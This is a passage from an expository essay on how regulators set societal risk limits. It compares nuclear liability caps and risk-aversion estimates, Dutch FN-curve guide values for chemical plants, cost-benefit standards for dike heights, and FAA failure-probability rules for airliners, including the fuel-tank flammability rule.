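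Even so, the resulting cost was small. Eeckhoudt and colleagues put it at 0.046 thousandths of a euro per kilowatt-hour, or €460,000 a year for a reactor generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2003) applied the same factor of 20 to a higher starting figure, added 25% for indirect economic effects and got 0.12 thousandths of a euro per kilowatt-hour, less than 1% of the cost of generating nuclear electricity. Both calculations used accident frequencies from safety assessments. If accidents were 100 times as frequent, the first estimate would rise to €46 million a year.

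### When a whole nation shares the loss

The risk-aversion multiplier depends on who pays. If the $200 billion loss falls on 500,000 people who each have $500,000 of wealth, including future income, each loses $400,000, or 80%, and the multiplier is 5. If 340 million Americans with the same wealth per person share the loss through taxes, each pays about $590 and the multiplier is 1.001, so risk aversion adds almost nothing.

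The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used this reasoning in a theorem they published in 1970. The extra amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk grows roughly with the square of the possible loss. Spreading the loss over twice as many people halves each person's share and cuts the extra amount each would pay to a quarter, so the total extra amount halves. Baumstark and Gollier point out that this holds for risks independent of the wider economy. Fukushima only partly met that condition, because the earthquake and tsunami that caused the accident were also costing Japanese taxpayers a great deal.

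In *Model Uncertainty and the Social Cost of Facing the Nuclear Lottery*, Bizet and Lévêque (2017) repeated the French calculation for an accident costing €354.5 billion. Half a million relocated people would lose about €505,000 each, another 1.5 million living nearby about €5,000 each, and the other 63 million about €1,200 each. A few thousand people in each of the first two groups would also die of cancer. Bizet and Lévêque gave equal weight to a safety assessment's estimate of accident frequency, 1 in 10 million a year, and a historical estimate, 1 in 10,000 a year.

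With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the cost came to about €2.0 per megawatt-hour. The paper's inputs imply an expected loss of €1.77 (its text gives €1.35), so risk aversion added only about 12%. The paper does not state how much wealth it assumed each person had, but it must have been more than €2.4 million, because a relocated person who also died of cancer would lose that much in its calculation. If relocated people had only €600,000 each, they would lose 84% of it, and risk aversion would multiply the expected loss from the whole accident, excluding cancer deaths, by nearly 5.

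A large multiplier is therefore mainly an argument for compensating victims. Compensation cannot restore lives, but if it were full and certain, it would move the financial loss from people it would ruin to people who would hardly notice it. An unfunded promise that Congress will consider compensation is worth less.

In *Optimal Nuclear Liability Insurance*, Louaas and Picard (2022) asked how much cover operators should provide if the only aim were to share the risk well. They estimated the cost of capital from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. They concluded that France's liability limit was probably too low, even without counting any effect on safety.

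Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, objects to relying on averages at all, because they treat a sudden disaster as equivalent to frequent small losses. Momal, who worked at France's nuclear safety institute, proposed valuing a loss x with probability p at

p^(1 − a) × x

where a higher a means more aversion. Colleagues at the institute answered questions such as how far the probability must fall to cut the risk to a tenth. Of 37 who returned the questionnaire, at most 30% were neutral about both accidents described. For a major accident, those who showed aversion had an average a above 0.6.

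With an a of 0.6, society should pay $2 billion a year, 1,000 times the expected annual loss, to remove the risk of the $200 billion accident. In 100 years it would have spent the full cost of the accident, which is expected only once in 100,000 years. The respondents also found the questions extremely hard, and many seem to have applied a simple formula such as squaring the number. Their answers may partly reflect doubt about the calculated probabilities, and it is better to handle that doubt by correcting the probabilities.

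### The case for caps and the case against

The industry argues that no one would build reactors without a cap. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* called for a permanent extension, or one of 40 to 50 years, to support new designs.

Heyes replies that needing a subsidy does not show that an activity deserves one. Congress meant the Act to protect a new industry for ten years. Heyes also argues that the industry is subsidised even though the government has never paid a claim, just as a driver whose car insurance was covered by the state would benefit every year, with or without a crash. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) adds that the government pays for managing spent fuel, which favours nuclear power over its competitors. Beyond Nuclear complained that the latest extension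 passed the House without a public hearing.

The better argument for the Act is that it protects victims. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* reports that Geoffrey Rothwell, whose early estimate critics often cite, later concluded that the public is better protected with the Act than without it. Without the Act, owners would buy what insurance they could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded their assets. A company whose only large asset was a ruined reactor might then pay little more than its insurance, whereas the pool provides $16 billion.

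This is a good reason to keep the pool, but it doesn't explain why the owner responsible should pay no more than the others. Charging that owner the first $5 billion would leave victims no worse off, but it would do little for safety. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the charge adds only $50,000 a year to the owner's expected loss.

A yearly government fee equal to the expected loss above the ceiling would do more. In the example, the fee would be $1.84 million. An operator who eliminated the risk would no longer owe it, so the $500,000 measure would be worth buying. But the government would have to base the fee on a calculated accident frequency, so operators would profit from making the calculation look better as well as from making the reactor safer.

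## The Dutch limits for chemical plants and flood defences

The Dutch government's rule for chemical plants allows an accident that kills ten times as many people only a hundredth as often. For floods, which can kill far more people than chemical accidents, the government mainly compares the cost of stronger dikes with the losses they prevent. The chemical rule is much stricter as written, but the government stopped treating it as a hard limit in 1993, and in 2002 it found that restoring the limit would cost tens of billions of euros.

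### How a hard limit became a guide value

Dutch officials call societal risk "group risk". Their rules grew out of studies in the early 1980s of six plants in the Rijnmond, the industrial area around Rotterdam, and of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). Roels, Verweij and colleagues (2014), in *Gezondheid en veiligheid in de Omgevingswet*, trace the criteria to a 1984 government memorandum on LPG. By 1985 group risk had a hard limit. On an FN curve, the limit for one installation was

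F = 0.001 / N²

| Deaths in the accident | Highest yearly frequency | Expected deaths a year at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The line counts only people who die within two or three weeks of an accident. Reactors come under a separate law. Another rule, which is still binding, protects individuals by banning homes, schools and hospitals wherever the yearly risk of death from one installation is above 1 in a million.

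Officials at first also had a lower level, below which they would ignore a risk. Parliament dropped it for individual risk in the early 1990s, arguing that a duty to keep risks as low as reasonably achievable would reduce them further anyway. But nobody turned that duty into concrete requirements. According to Roels and colleagues, other interests then pushed to use all the room below the limit, so the highest risk the government would tolerate became the ordinary standard of protection.

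In 1993 the environment minister told parliament that the group-risk figures were guide values. A local authority could exceed them if it gave reasons, after considering the emergency services, the importance of the activity and the cost of making it safer. For existing sites the guide value was a hundred times laxer, at 1 in 1,000 a year for ten deaths. The government considered restoring a hard limit in 2002, but found this would affect 89,000 homes in 150 projects. A 2004 decree wrote the stricter figures into law, but only as guide values.

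A rough calculation shows why the government hesitated. Suppose each of the 150 projects had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident with ten deaths. Together they would cause an average of 1.5 deaths a year, or 75 over 50 years. Spending €20 billion to prevent all of them would cost about €270 million per death prevented, more than a hundred times the £2 million used for activities A and B.

### Planning under the Environment Act

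Since 2024 the Environment Act has governed building near hazardous sites. Local plans must take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026) by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. But the national test against a guide value no longer applies. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* describes its replacement, "attention areas" that a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach. Planners must consider the people inside them. According to Omgevingsweb, this makes the decision less technical and better protects people who cannot easily escape.

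Probability matters much less in the new method. RIVM tells analysts to base the attention areas on every accident in the calculation, however unlikely. A tank expected to burst once in 100,000 years can therefore have the same attention area as one expected to burst once in 10 million years, although the expected harm from the first is a hundred times as great.

The old guide value for group risk is still used in Zuid-Holland, the province that contains the port of Rotterdam. The province's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) requires a calculation where a development might push group risk above that value.

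It is also hard to calculate whether a plant meets a guide value of 1 in a billion a year. For a large storage tank, the official method uses three failures to represent all the others: the tank bursts, it empties within ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10 mm hole. The method leaves out sabotage and terrorism, because their probability is hard to estimate and changes from year to year. If one plant had a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an attack that killed 1,000 people, that risk alone would be a hundred times the guide value.

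Officials can also weaken a strict limit by delaying updates to the risk calculation. RIVM reports that the ministry does not always adopt new findings immediately, because higher calculated risks could block building or force expensive changes at existing sites. Some of the failure rates used in the calculation are based on a consensus about what was affordable as well as on data. A plant's official risk can therefore stay below the limit after scientists have learned that the real risk is higher.

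### What the slope does

On the logarithmic scales usually used for FN curves, the Dutch rule is a straight line with a slope of −2. This slope keeps N² × F constant, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. A slope of −1 would keep N × F constant, so the accident would have to be only ten times rarer. For a plant with only one possible accident, a slope of −1 allows the same expected deaths whatever the accident's size, while the Dutch rule allows fewer expected deaths as the accident gets larger.

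This affects housing as much as industry. Suppose an LPG depot has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, which is exactly the guide value. New flats are then built nearby, and the same accident would kill 20. Expected deaths double, but the guide value for 20 deaths is 1 in 400,000, so the same depot now exceeds it fourfold.

Steep lines were first proposed for reactors. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed choosing reactor sites by calculating risk, whereas earlier rules had required a certain distance from towns. Farmer drew a limit line on a graph of the size of a radioactive release against how often it might happen. The first version of the line had a slope of −1. The version with actual numbers had a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer. Momal interprets the steeper line as aversion to disasters.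 But Farmer plotted radioactivity, not deaths, so the graph doesn't directly show how much more weight Farmer gave to a death in a large accident.

HSE has preferred a slope of −1 for chemical sites. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) describes trials in which HSE compared sites against lines of that slope. The next table extends HSE's benchmark of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year along a line with the same slope.

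| Deaths | Britain, slope −1 | Netherlands, slope −2 | Dutch figure is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 times |

About 50 of Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded HSE's benchmark. The Dutch guide value for 50 deaths is 500 times stricter, so many more of those sites would probably exceed it. For 100 deaths at a chemical plant, the Dutch value is 1 in 10 million a year, the same frequency at which ONR's inspectors stop pressing reactor operators for improvements. However, the British benchmark is stricter in practice than its figure alone, because operators below it must still reduce risk under ALARP, while a Dutch authority could accept a plant above the guide value.

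HSE has also considered a weighted risk integral, which reduces the whole curve to one number:

risk integral = sum of f × Nᵃ over all possible accidents

Here f is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people. When the exponent a is 1, the result is the expected number of deaths. A larger exponent, such as the 1.2 in the American proposal of 1980, gives extra weight to large accidents. With an exponent of 1.4, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 631 deaths.

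O'Donnell lists several weaknesses. The largest accidents dominate the number, although their frequencies and death tolls are the least certain. When the exponent is above 1, developers can also lower the total by splitting a project into smaller applications, known as "salami slicing". Suppose a developer wants to house 100 people where one accident would kill them all. As a single project, they count as 631 deaths. If the developer submits ten applications for ten people each and officials assess them separately, each counts as about 25 deaths and the total is 251. The balance of opinion in HSE's project was against using any such weighting, partly because reviewers found little evidence that the public wants it.

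### Evans and Verlander's objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, and that regulators should minimise the average harm from accidents.

For example, suppose a chlorine works has an accident that kills 100 people an average of 1.1 times in 10 million years, which exceeds the Dutch line by 10%. An LPG depot has an accident that kills ten people an average of once in 100,000 years, which just meets the line. The expected number of deaths is 0.000011 a year at the chlorine works and 0.0001 a year at the depot, so the depot is expected to kill about nine times as many people even though it meets the line.

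That result is consistent with the view that harm grows with the square of the death toll, which also implies that the chlorine works is slightly worse. The more serious problem arises when a regulator considers several accidents together, and it affects lines of any slope.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of F = 1/N. One system has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and another has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit. If the two are assessed as one system, the limit is doubled to 2/N because it covers both. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, which is only 55% of the limit of 0.2. If both kinds of accident became 50% more frequent, each system would exceed its own limit, but the pair would still meet the combined one.

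This happens because a limit line tests only the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it, not how much risk lies elsewhere on the curve. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares two plants that both meet a line of slope −1. One has a single type of accident and 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other has a curve that touches the line at every number of deaths, and 0.075 expected deaths a year.

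The inconsistency remains even when large accidents count for more. If harm grows with N², the assumption that justifies the Dutch slope, then a plant whose only accident kills ten people, and which just meets the guide value, scores 0.001 a year. A plant that touches the line at every number of deaths from 10 to 1,000 scores 0.01. Both plants pass, although the second is ten times as harmful by this measure.

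For pipelines and transport routes, the Dutch guide value is ten times higher than for a plant and applies to each kilometre separately. A 10 km pipeline can therefore have accidents that kill a given number of people a hundred times as often as a plant can.

### Replies in defence of the lines

The most practical reply is that a regulator need not treat the line as decisive. HSE's project described FN curves as the generally accepted way to present societal risk and found no significant disadvantage in them, citing a 1998 response by I. L. Hirst to the objection. In the trials, officials used the lines only for an initial view. The curve then showed whether rare large accidents or frequent small ones caused most of the expected deaths, which a single total would hide. This is a good argument for drawing the curve but a weaker one for a hard limit, because the inconsistent verdicts are harmless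 only if someone can overrule them.

There is also a mathematical argument for the slope of −2. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, whose method TU Delft sets out, proposed limiting the average national death toll plus three standard deviations. Suppose a country has M plants, and each has a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of the national toll is then about N√(Mp). For rare accidents the average is small by comparison, so the rule becomes approximately

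3N√(Mp) ≤ 100β, or p ≤ (100β / 3√M)² / N²

β is a policy factor that is lower for risks that people do not choose and do not benefit from. With 1,000 plants and a β of 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.001/N², exactly the Dutch guide value. If every plant sat on the line, the national standard deviation would be one death a year, whatever the size of the accident.

The derivation explains where the square comes from, but it depends on choosing to limit a standard deviation. A country that wanted to lose as few people as possible would limit the average number of deaths. The value of β also looks chosen to fit. The committee's approach suggests a β of 0.01 for a factory, which would make the line nine times stricter.

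Others defend the slope as a way to account for indirect harm, such as lost confidence and social disruption. Dutch policy does describe group risk as a way to limit disruption. Høj calculated that if preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 implies that an accident with 100 deaths does 69 billion francs of indirect damage. That is about half the cost of Fukushima, even though the accident might contaminate no land. For 1,000 deaths, the figure is about 7 trillion francs. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage itself, which would make the rule steeper only for accidents that cause it.

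### The best height for a dike

On 1 February 1953 the sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and destroyed about 9,000 buildings (van Dantzig, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, 1956). Until then, engineers had strengthened dikes mainly on the basis of experience, without aiming for a particular level of safety (TU Delft, *Economic Optimization Example*). David van Dantzig, a mathematician on the committee that the government set up after the flood, worked out how high the dikes should be.

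Van Dantzig assumed that the chance of a flood falls exponentially as the dike rises. If the present yearly chance is p₀, raising the dike by x metres reduces it to p₀e^(−αx), where α describes how quickly higher tides become rarer. In a simple version, each metre costs k, a flood does damage V, and the discount rate is r. The total cost is the cost of building plus the present value of all future expected losses:

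kx + p₀e^(−αx)V / r

The dike is high enough when one more metre would cost as much as it saves, which means k = αpV/r. The best flood probability and the best increase in height are therefore

p = rk / (αV) and x = ln(p₀/p) / α

Suppose a flood would do €10 billion of damage, and the chance of one is now 1 in 100 each year. Each metre added to the dike's height costs €100 million and cuts that chance tenfold (so α is 2.3). The discount rate is 2.5%.

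| Dike raised by | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Present value of expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 100 | €0 | €4,000 million | €4,000 million |
| 1 m | 1 in 1,000 | €100 million | €400 million | €500 million |
| 2 m | 1 in 10,000 | €200 million | €40 million | €240 million |
| 3 m | 1 in 100,000 | €300 million | €4 million | €304 million |

The exact optimum is 1.96 m, which gives a flood about once in 9,200 years. If a flood did ten times the damage, the optimal flood probability would be ten times lower. The formula thus works like a line with a slope of −1, measured in money instead of deaths. V can include deaths at their official value, but the formula gives them no extra weight when many occur in the same flood.

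The optimal height is not very sensitive to errors in p₀ or V. If floods are ten times as frequent or as damaging as the engineers think, the dike should be one metre higher. An error in α matters more. If each metre cuts the chance of flooding only fivefold, a dike raised by 2 m floods once in 2,500 years instead of once in 10,000. Such an error is a real concern because the 1953 flood stands out from the straight line that van Dantzig fitted to earlier tides, according to *Optimal Static Decisions*, a set of university course notes for CEVE 421/521. The model also covers only water that comes over the top. If the dike has a separate 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of giving way from below, raising it cannot bring the yearly chance of flooding below 1 in 5,000.

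The economist Carel Eijgenraam found a different fault in Van Dantzig's rule, which returns a dike to the same flood probability after every improvement even though the land behind it becomes more valuable as the economy grows. Analysts were still using the rule half a century later, according to Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. He called the old solution "both incomplete and wrong" and proposed keeping the expected loss, not the probability, within fixed bounds. At 2% growth, the damage in the example would double in 35 years, so the standard should tighten from about 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 18,400, which takes another 30 cm of dike. Because every construction project has large fixed costs, building in occasional large steps is cheaper than adding a little every year. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, a later paper by Eijgenraam and colleagues, gives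 a formula for timing those steps.

### The flood standards of 2017

Older Dutch standards specified a water level that a dike had to withstand, such as one expected once in 1,250 years along the upper rivers. Since 2017 the law has instead limited the chance that a stretch of dike fails. Cost-benefit analysis like Eijgenraam's helped to set the new limits, as did a minimum level of safety for every resident.

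In 2014 the government proposed that nobody behind a dike should face a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000. In TU Delft's example, a flood kills one in ten of the people in its path, so the limit allows such a flood at most once in 10,000 years. Where cost-benefit analysis justifies a stronger dike, the stricter limit applies.

The individual limit matters most where few people live. Suppose a flood in a small polder would do €100 million of damage and kill one resident in 100, and that the cost of raising the dike and the likelihood of a flood are the same as in the earlier example. Raising the dike isn't worthwhile economically, but the individual limit still requires a flood probability of 1 in 1,000, which takes one more metre of dike. That metre costs €100 million and prevents losses worth €36 million, so the country spends €64 million more than it saves to give those residents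 the same basic protection as everyone else. As with the British rule for workers at high risk, the reason for the extra spending is fairness to individuals, not the size of the disaster.

The individual risk limit for floods is ten times as high as the one for chemical plants. One reason, based on the committee's policy factor, is that people do not choose to be at risk from floods but do benefit from living in a prosperous delta, whereas neighbours of a chemical plant may get nothing from it. This could explain why the level of protection differs, but not why the slope does.

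### A reactor behind a dike

The nuclear power station at Borssele stands beside an estuary in Zeeland, the province hit hardest by the 1953 flood. Suppose every dike failure there caused an accident costing €150 billion, and a short stretch of dike could be raised for €10 million per metre of added height. With the other figures unchanged, Van Dantzig's formula gives the lowest expected total cost at a flood probability of about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

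That is 150 times stricter than the standard in the first example, even though the calculation includes no aversion to large disasters. The greater damage accounts for a factor of 15, and the cheaper dike for a factor of 10. If only one dike failure in ten led to a meltdown, the standard would be about 1 in 140,000, ignoring other flood damage.

Raising the dike may not be the cheapest protection, though. If waterproof equipment at Borssele cut the chance of a meltdown after a flood from one in ten to one in 100, the dike could be a metre lower for the same nuclear risk. A standard for the dike alone leaves out that option, which is another reason to compare costs and expected losses across the whole system.

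### Why chemical plants have the steeper rule

If the Dutch applied the chemical guide value to floods, it would allow a disaster on the scale of 1953 only once in about 3 billion years. The flood committee also suggested a steep line for dikes. In a TU Delft example with 100 separate dike systems, this line is 0.11/N² and is the strictest of the three criteria where many people could die.

Meeting such a line would be expensive. Suppose a flood would kill 1,000 people and do €50 billion of damage in total, and each metre of dike again costs €100 million. An expected-value calculation would set the flood probability at 1 in 46,000 a year, whereas the steep line would require 1 in 9 million. Reaching the lower probability would take another 2.3 m of dike, which would cost €230 million and prevent expected losses worth €43 million.

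A likely reason the flood standards rely mainly on expected value is that taxpayers pay for the dikes and would also pay for much of the damage, so the government has to weigh one against the other. With chemical plants, a ministry could set a strict limit and leave companies, developers and town councils to bear the cost. After the ministry added up that cost in 2002, it kept the guide value but did not make it binding. Aversion to many deaths at once can't explain why floods are treated differently, because they are the larger danger.

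Flood analysts put a price on buildings, land and lost production, whereas the limit line for chemical plants counts only immediate deaths. A steeper slope could make up for some of the damage it leaves out, but only by chance.

Rapeli (2023), in *Comparison of societal risk acceptance criteria in different areas of society*, found that risk limits depend more on the country or body that sets them than on the industry. The gap between the British and Dutch lines for chemical plants fits that finding. But Rapeli compared transport, the process industry and nuclear power, and did not include floods. The Dutch rules for dikes and chemical plants show that limits can differ just as much within one country.

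## Civil aviation: a strict limit for a bounded accident

Any single failure that could destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This limit looks far stricter than any for reactors because it applies to one failure and one flight hour. An airliner has many such possible failures and flies thousands of hours a year, so the yearly limit for one aircraft is about three times as lenient as the American figure for core damage at one reactor. There are also many more airliners than reactors, so aviation has more accidents to learn from. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, showed that a flaw shared by a whole fleet can cost far more than the crashes themselves.

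### Where one in a billion comes from

The number goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators wrote safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in 1982. Guidance for manufacturers, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), retraces the reasoning:

1. Airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours.
2. Faults in aircraft systems, such as the flight controls or the electrics, caused roughly 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Systems on a new aircraft should do no worse.
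3. Adding up the probabilities of every dangerous fault was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 "catastrophic failure conditions" and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, starts from the same accident rate and attributes the same 10% of accidents to aircraft systems. The figure of 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions was a guess. If a modern airliner had 500 such conditions, each occurring at the maximum permitted rate, its systems would cause one accident per 2 million flight hours.

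Less serious failures have looser limits.

| Severity | What the failure does | Highest frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

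The FAA calls a catastrophic failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen during the working life of an aircraft type. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours. A failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours then has a 31% chance of happening at least once. If the type had 100 possible failures at that limit, they would together cause about 37 crashes on average over the same period.

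Airliners have become much safer since the 1960s, but the FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it considers the resulting level of safety acceptable. It says the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

### The ban on single failures

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

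The ban makes sense because nobody can test a part for a billion hours. If a catastrophe needs two independent failures in the same hour, each can happen about once in 30,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure. The calculation depends on the failures being independent, so manufacturers look for shared causes in three ways.

- Zonal safety analysis examines each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
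- Particular risk analysis takes an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, and traces everything it could disable.
- Common mode analysis looks for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect supposedly separate equipment.

A zonal analysis of Fukushima Daiichi would have shown that the switchboards were together in the basements. Common mode analysis is harder, because the shared mistake may be invisible until it causes a failure. In 2015 the FAA warned that all the main generators on a Boeing 787 could shut down together after 248 days of continuous power, because their control units ran the same software with the same counter.

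The ban has exceptions. Separate rules cover bursting engine discs, for example, and manufacturers may disregard a failure that any experienced engineer would call physically implausible, though they may not use a calculated probability to argue that it is.

The FAA regulation *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also restricts failures that stay hidden. This restriction applies when two failures would together be catastrophic and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the chance of the other failure must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour.

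In one FAA example, a hidden failure occurs four times in a million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. The combined probability of this failure and the second one needed for disaster is still only one in a billion, but the design breaks the new rule. Checking every 250 hours would make it comply. The rule protects passengers on an aircraft that is already one failure away from disaster, a danger that an average over all flights would hide.

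The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had adopted similar criteria in January 2020, and the FAA changed its draft to match them more closely. One difference concerns systems whose failure could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider all single failures of this kind, while the European text does not explicitly mention single failures. Airbus asked the FAA to exempt single failures shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported the FAA.

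### Does the number of people aboard matter?

The rules for large airliners set the same limit for a jet with 50 people aboard as for one with 500, although the larger jet has ten times the expected deaths per hour. A limit based on expected deaths would be ten times stricter for the larger jet, and one with the Dutch slope of −2 would be 100 times stricter.

The risk to each passenger stays the same. If 100 conditions are all at the limit, that risk is 1 in 10 million per flight hour, or 1 in 200,000 a year for someone who flies 50 hours. HSE would call this tolerable. The aviation limit therefore works like the NRC's health objectives, which limit the risk to an average person living near a plant, however many people live there.

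Size does affect the limit between categories of aircraft. For a small aircraft with one piston engine, FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure as often as once in a million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for airliners. But Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that EASA plans to use a limit of once in a billion hours for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Air taxis seat only a few people, so the number aboard can't explain the strict limit. A more likely reason is the risk to people on the ground, who did not choose it.

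### Airliners and reactors on one scale

Boeing told the FAA that its passenger aircraft fly between 3,000 and 4,250 hours a year. At the lower figure, 100 failure conditions at the limit give

100 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000 = 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,300 per aircraft each year. The NRC's figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and Rose and Sweeting's historical rate of core melts was 1 in 3,700. Machine for machine, the two industries have similar limits.

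The next table multiplies these limits by the number of airliners or reactors and the harm from each accident. It assumes 25,000 airliners and 440 reactors worldwide. For the airliner accident, it uses the FAA's estimate of a $1.13 billion loss when an average airliner explodes in flight, killing 142 people. For the reactor accident, it uses the cost of Fukushima.

| | Airliners | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
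| Yearly limit for one machine | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents worldwide at that limit | 7.5 a year | One every 23 years |
| Harm from one accident | $1.13 billion | $170 billion |
| Expected loss per machine | $340,000 a year | $17 million a year |
| Expected loss worldwide | $8.5 billion a year | $7.5 billion a year |

The worldwide losses are nearly equal, but aviation's would come from a crash every seven weeks and the nuclear industry's from one very expensive accident every couple of decades. The reactor column is pessimistic because core damage can stay mostly inside the plant, as it did at Three Mile Island. The aircraft column excludes crashes caused by pilots, weather or anything else outside the aircraft's systems.

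The expected loss from a reactor at its limit is 50 times that from an airliner at its limit. Halving the risk would be worth up to $8.5 million a year for the reactor and $170,000 a year for the airliner. Expected value can therefore justify much more safety spending per reactor than per airliner, even though the accident frequencies are similar and deaths in large accidents get no extra weight.

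### What frequent accidents teach

If airliners crashed 7.5 times a year because of system failures, regulators would count about 75 in ten years. If the true rate were double, they would count about 150 and would almost certainly notice the difference. For reactors, the chance of ten years without an accident is 64% at the limit and still 41% at double that rate.

Aviation's record also shows that its limits do not determine the accident rate. At the old rate of one severe accident per million hours, 25,000 airliners would have 75 such accidents a year. The actual number is far lower, partly because investigators have traced many crashes to causes that designers or airlines could fix.

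Fixing a problem can still take a long time. In 2024 the FAA issued a regulation to address recommendations that American accident investigators had made in 1999, about rudders and jammed flight controls, and in 2002, about worn parts. The agency had dealt with some of these problems earlier by setting conditions on individual designs, but the general rule came 25 years after the 1999 recommendations.

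Frequent crashes also provide less evidence about any particular failure than about aviation as a whole. A single failure condition can be as rare as a meltdown, leaving regulators to argue from a handful of events, as they did with exploding fuel tanks.

### The fuel-tank rule

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people aboard. Vapour in the nearly empty centre fuel tank had ignited. Investigators never identified the ignition source for certain, but thought a short circuit had probably sent too much voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring.

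The FAA first ordered airlines and manufacturers to remove possible sources of ignition, but reviews of each design missed several. A loose screw could fall into a fuel pump and cause a spark, and one Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its tank and the wheel well, near the hot brakes. In 2006 a wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore after a sleeve added to prevent sparks had worn out.

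The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) therefore also requires airlines to make the vapour less likely to burn, for example by pumping nitrogen into the tank. A spark can't ignite the vapour if the oxygen level is below about 12%. This safeguard works whatever causes the spark, including causes nobody has thought of.

To estimate the benefit, the FAA assumed one explosion per 100 million flight hours without any fixes. The affected passenger aircraft would fly 364 million hours, which gives 3.64 explosions. The agency assumed that removing ignition sources would prevent half of these. Because installing the new equipment would take years, the rule would prevent only about 1.5 of the remaining 1.8.

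The FAA valued each prevented death at $5.5 million and added $292 million per explosion for passengers who would stop flying for a while. At a 7% discount rate, the benefits came to $657 million and the costs to $1,012 million. The following table shows benefits minus costs, in millions of dollars, under other assumptions.

| Explosions already prevented by removing ignition sources | $3 million per death | $5.5 million per death | $8 million per death |
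|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −308 | −23 | +230 |
| 50% | −543 | −355 | −184 |
| 75% | −777 | −682 | −598 |

A 3% discount rate barely changes the main result, because many of the costs, such as extra fuel, also fall in later years.

The airlines opposed the rule. Their trade body, the Air Transport Association, counted three explosions in 420 million hours, or one in 140 million, in its *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley, Administrator, Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2008). The association also cited a study by Sandia, a US national laboratory, which found that removing ignition sources had already cut the risk tenfold. That would leave one explosion in 1.4 billion hours, within the usual limit for a catastrophic failure.

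On those figures the rule's benefits would fall to about $94 million, less than a tenth of the cost, so even a British disproportion factor of 10 would not make it compulsory. The explosion count does little to support the airlines, though, because at the FAA's rate one would expect 4.2 explosions in 420 million hours, and the chance of three or fewer is 40%. The dispute about the tenfold reduction is more important. Sandia calculated the reduction with a fault tree, which includes only the causes that analysts have identified, and the FAA kept finding causes that earlier reviews had missed. For the same reason the agency refused to set a limit of one in a billion for fuel tanks. It did not think anyone could accurately estimate the probability of human error.

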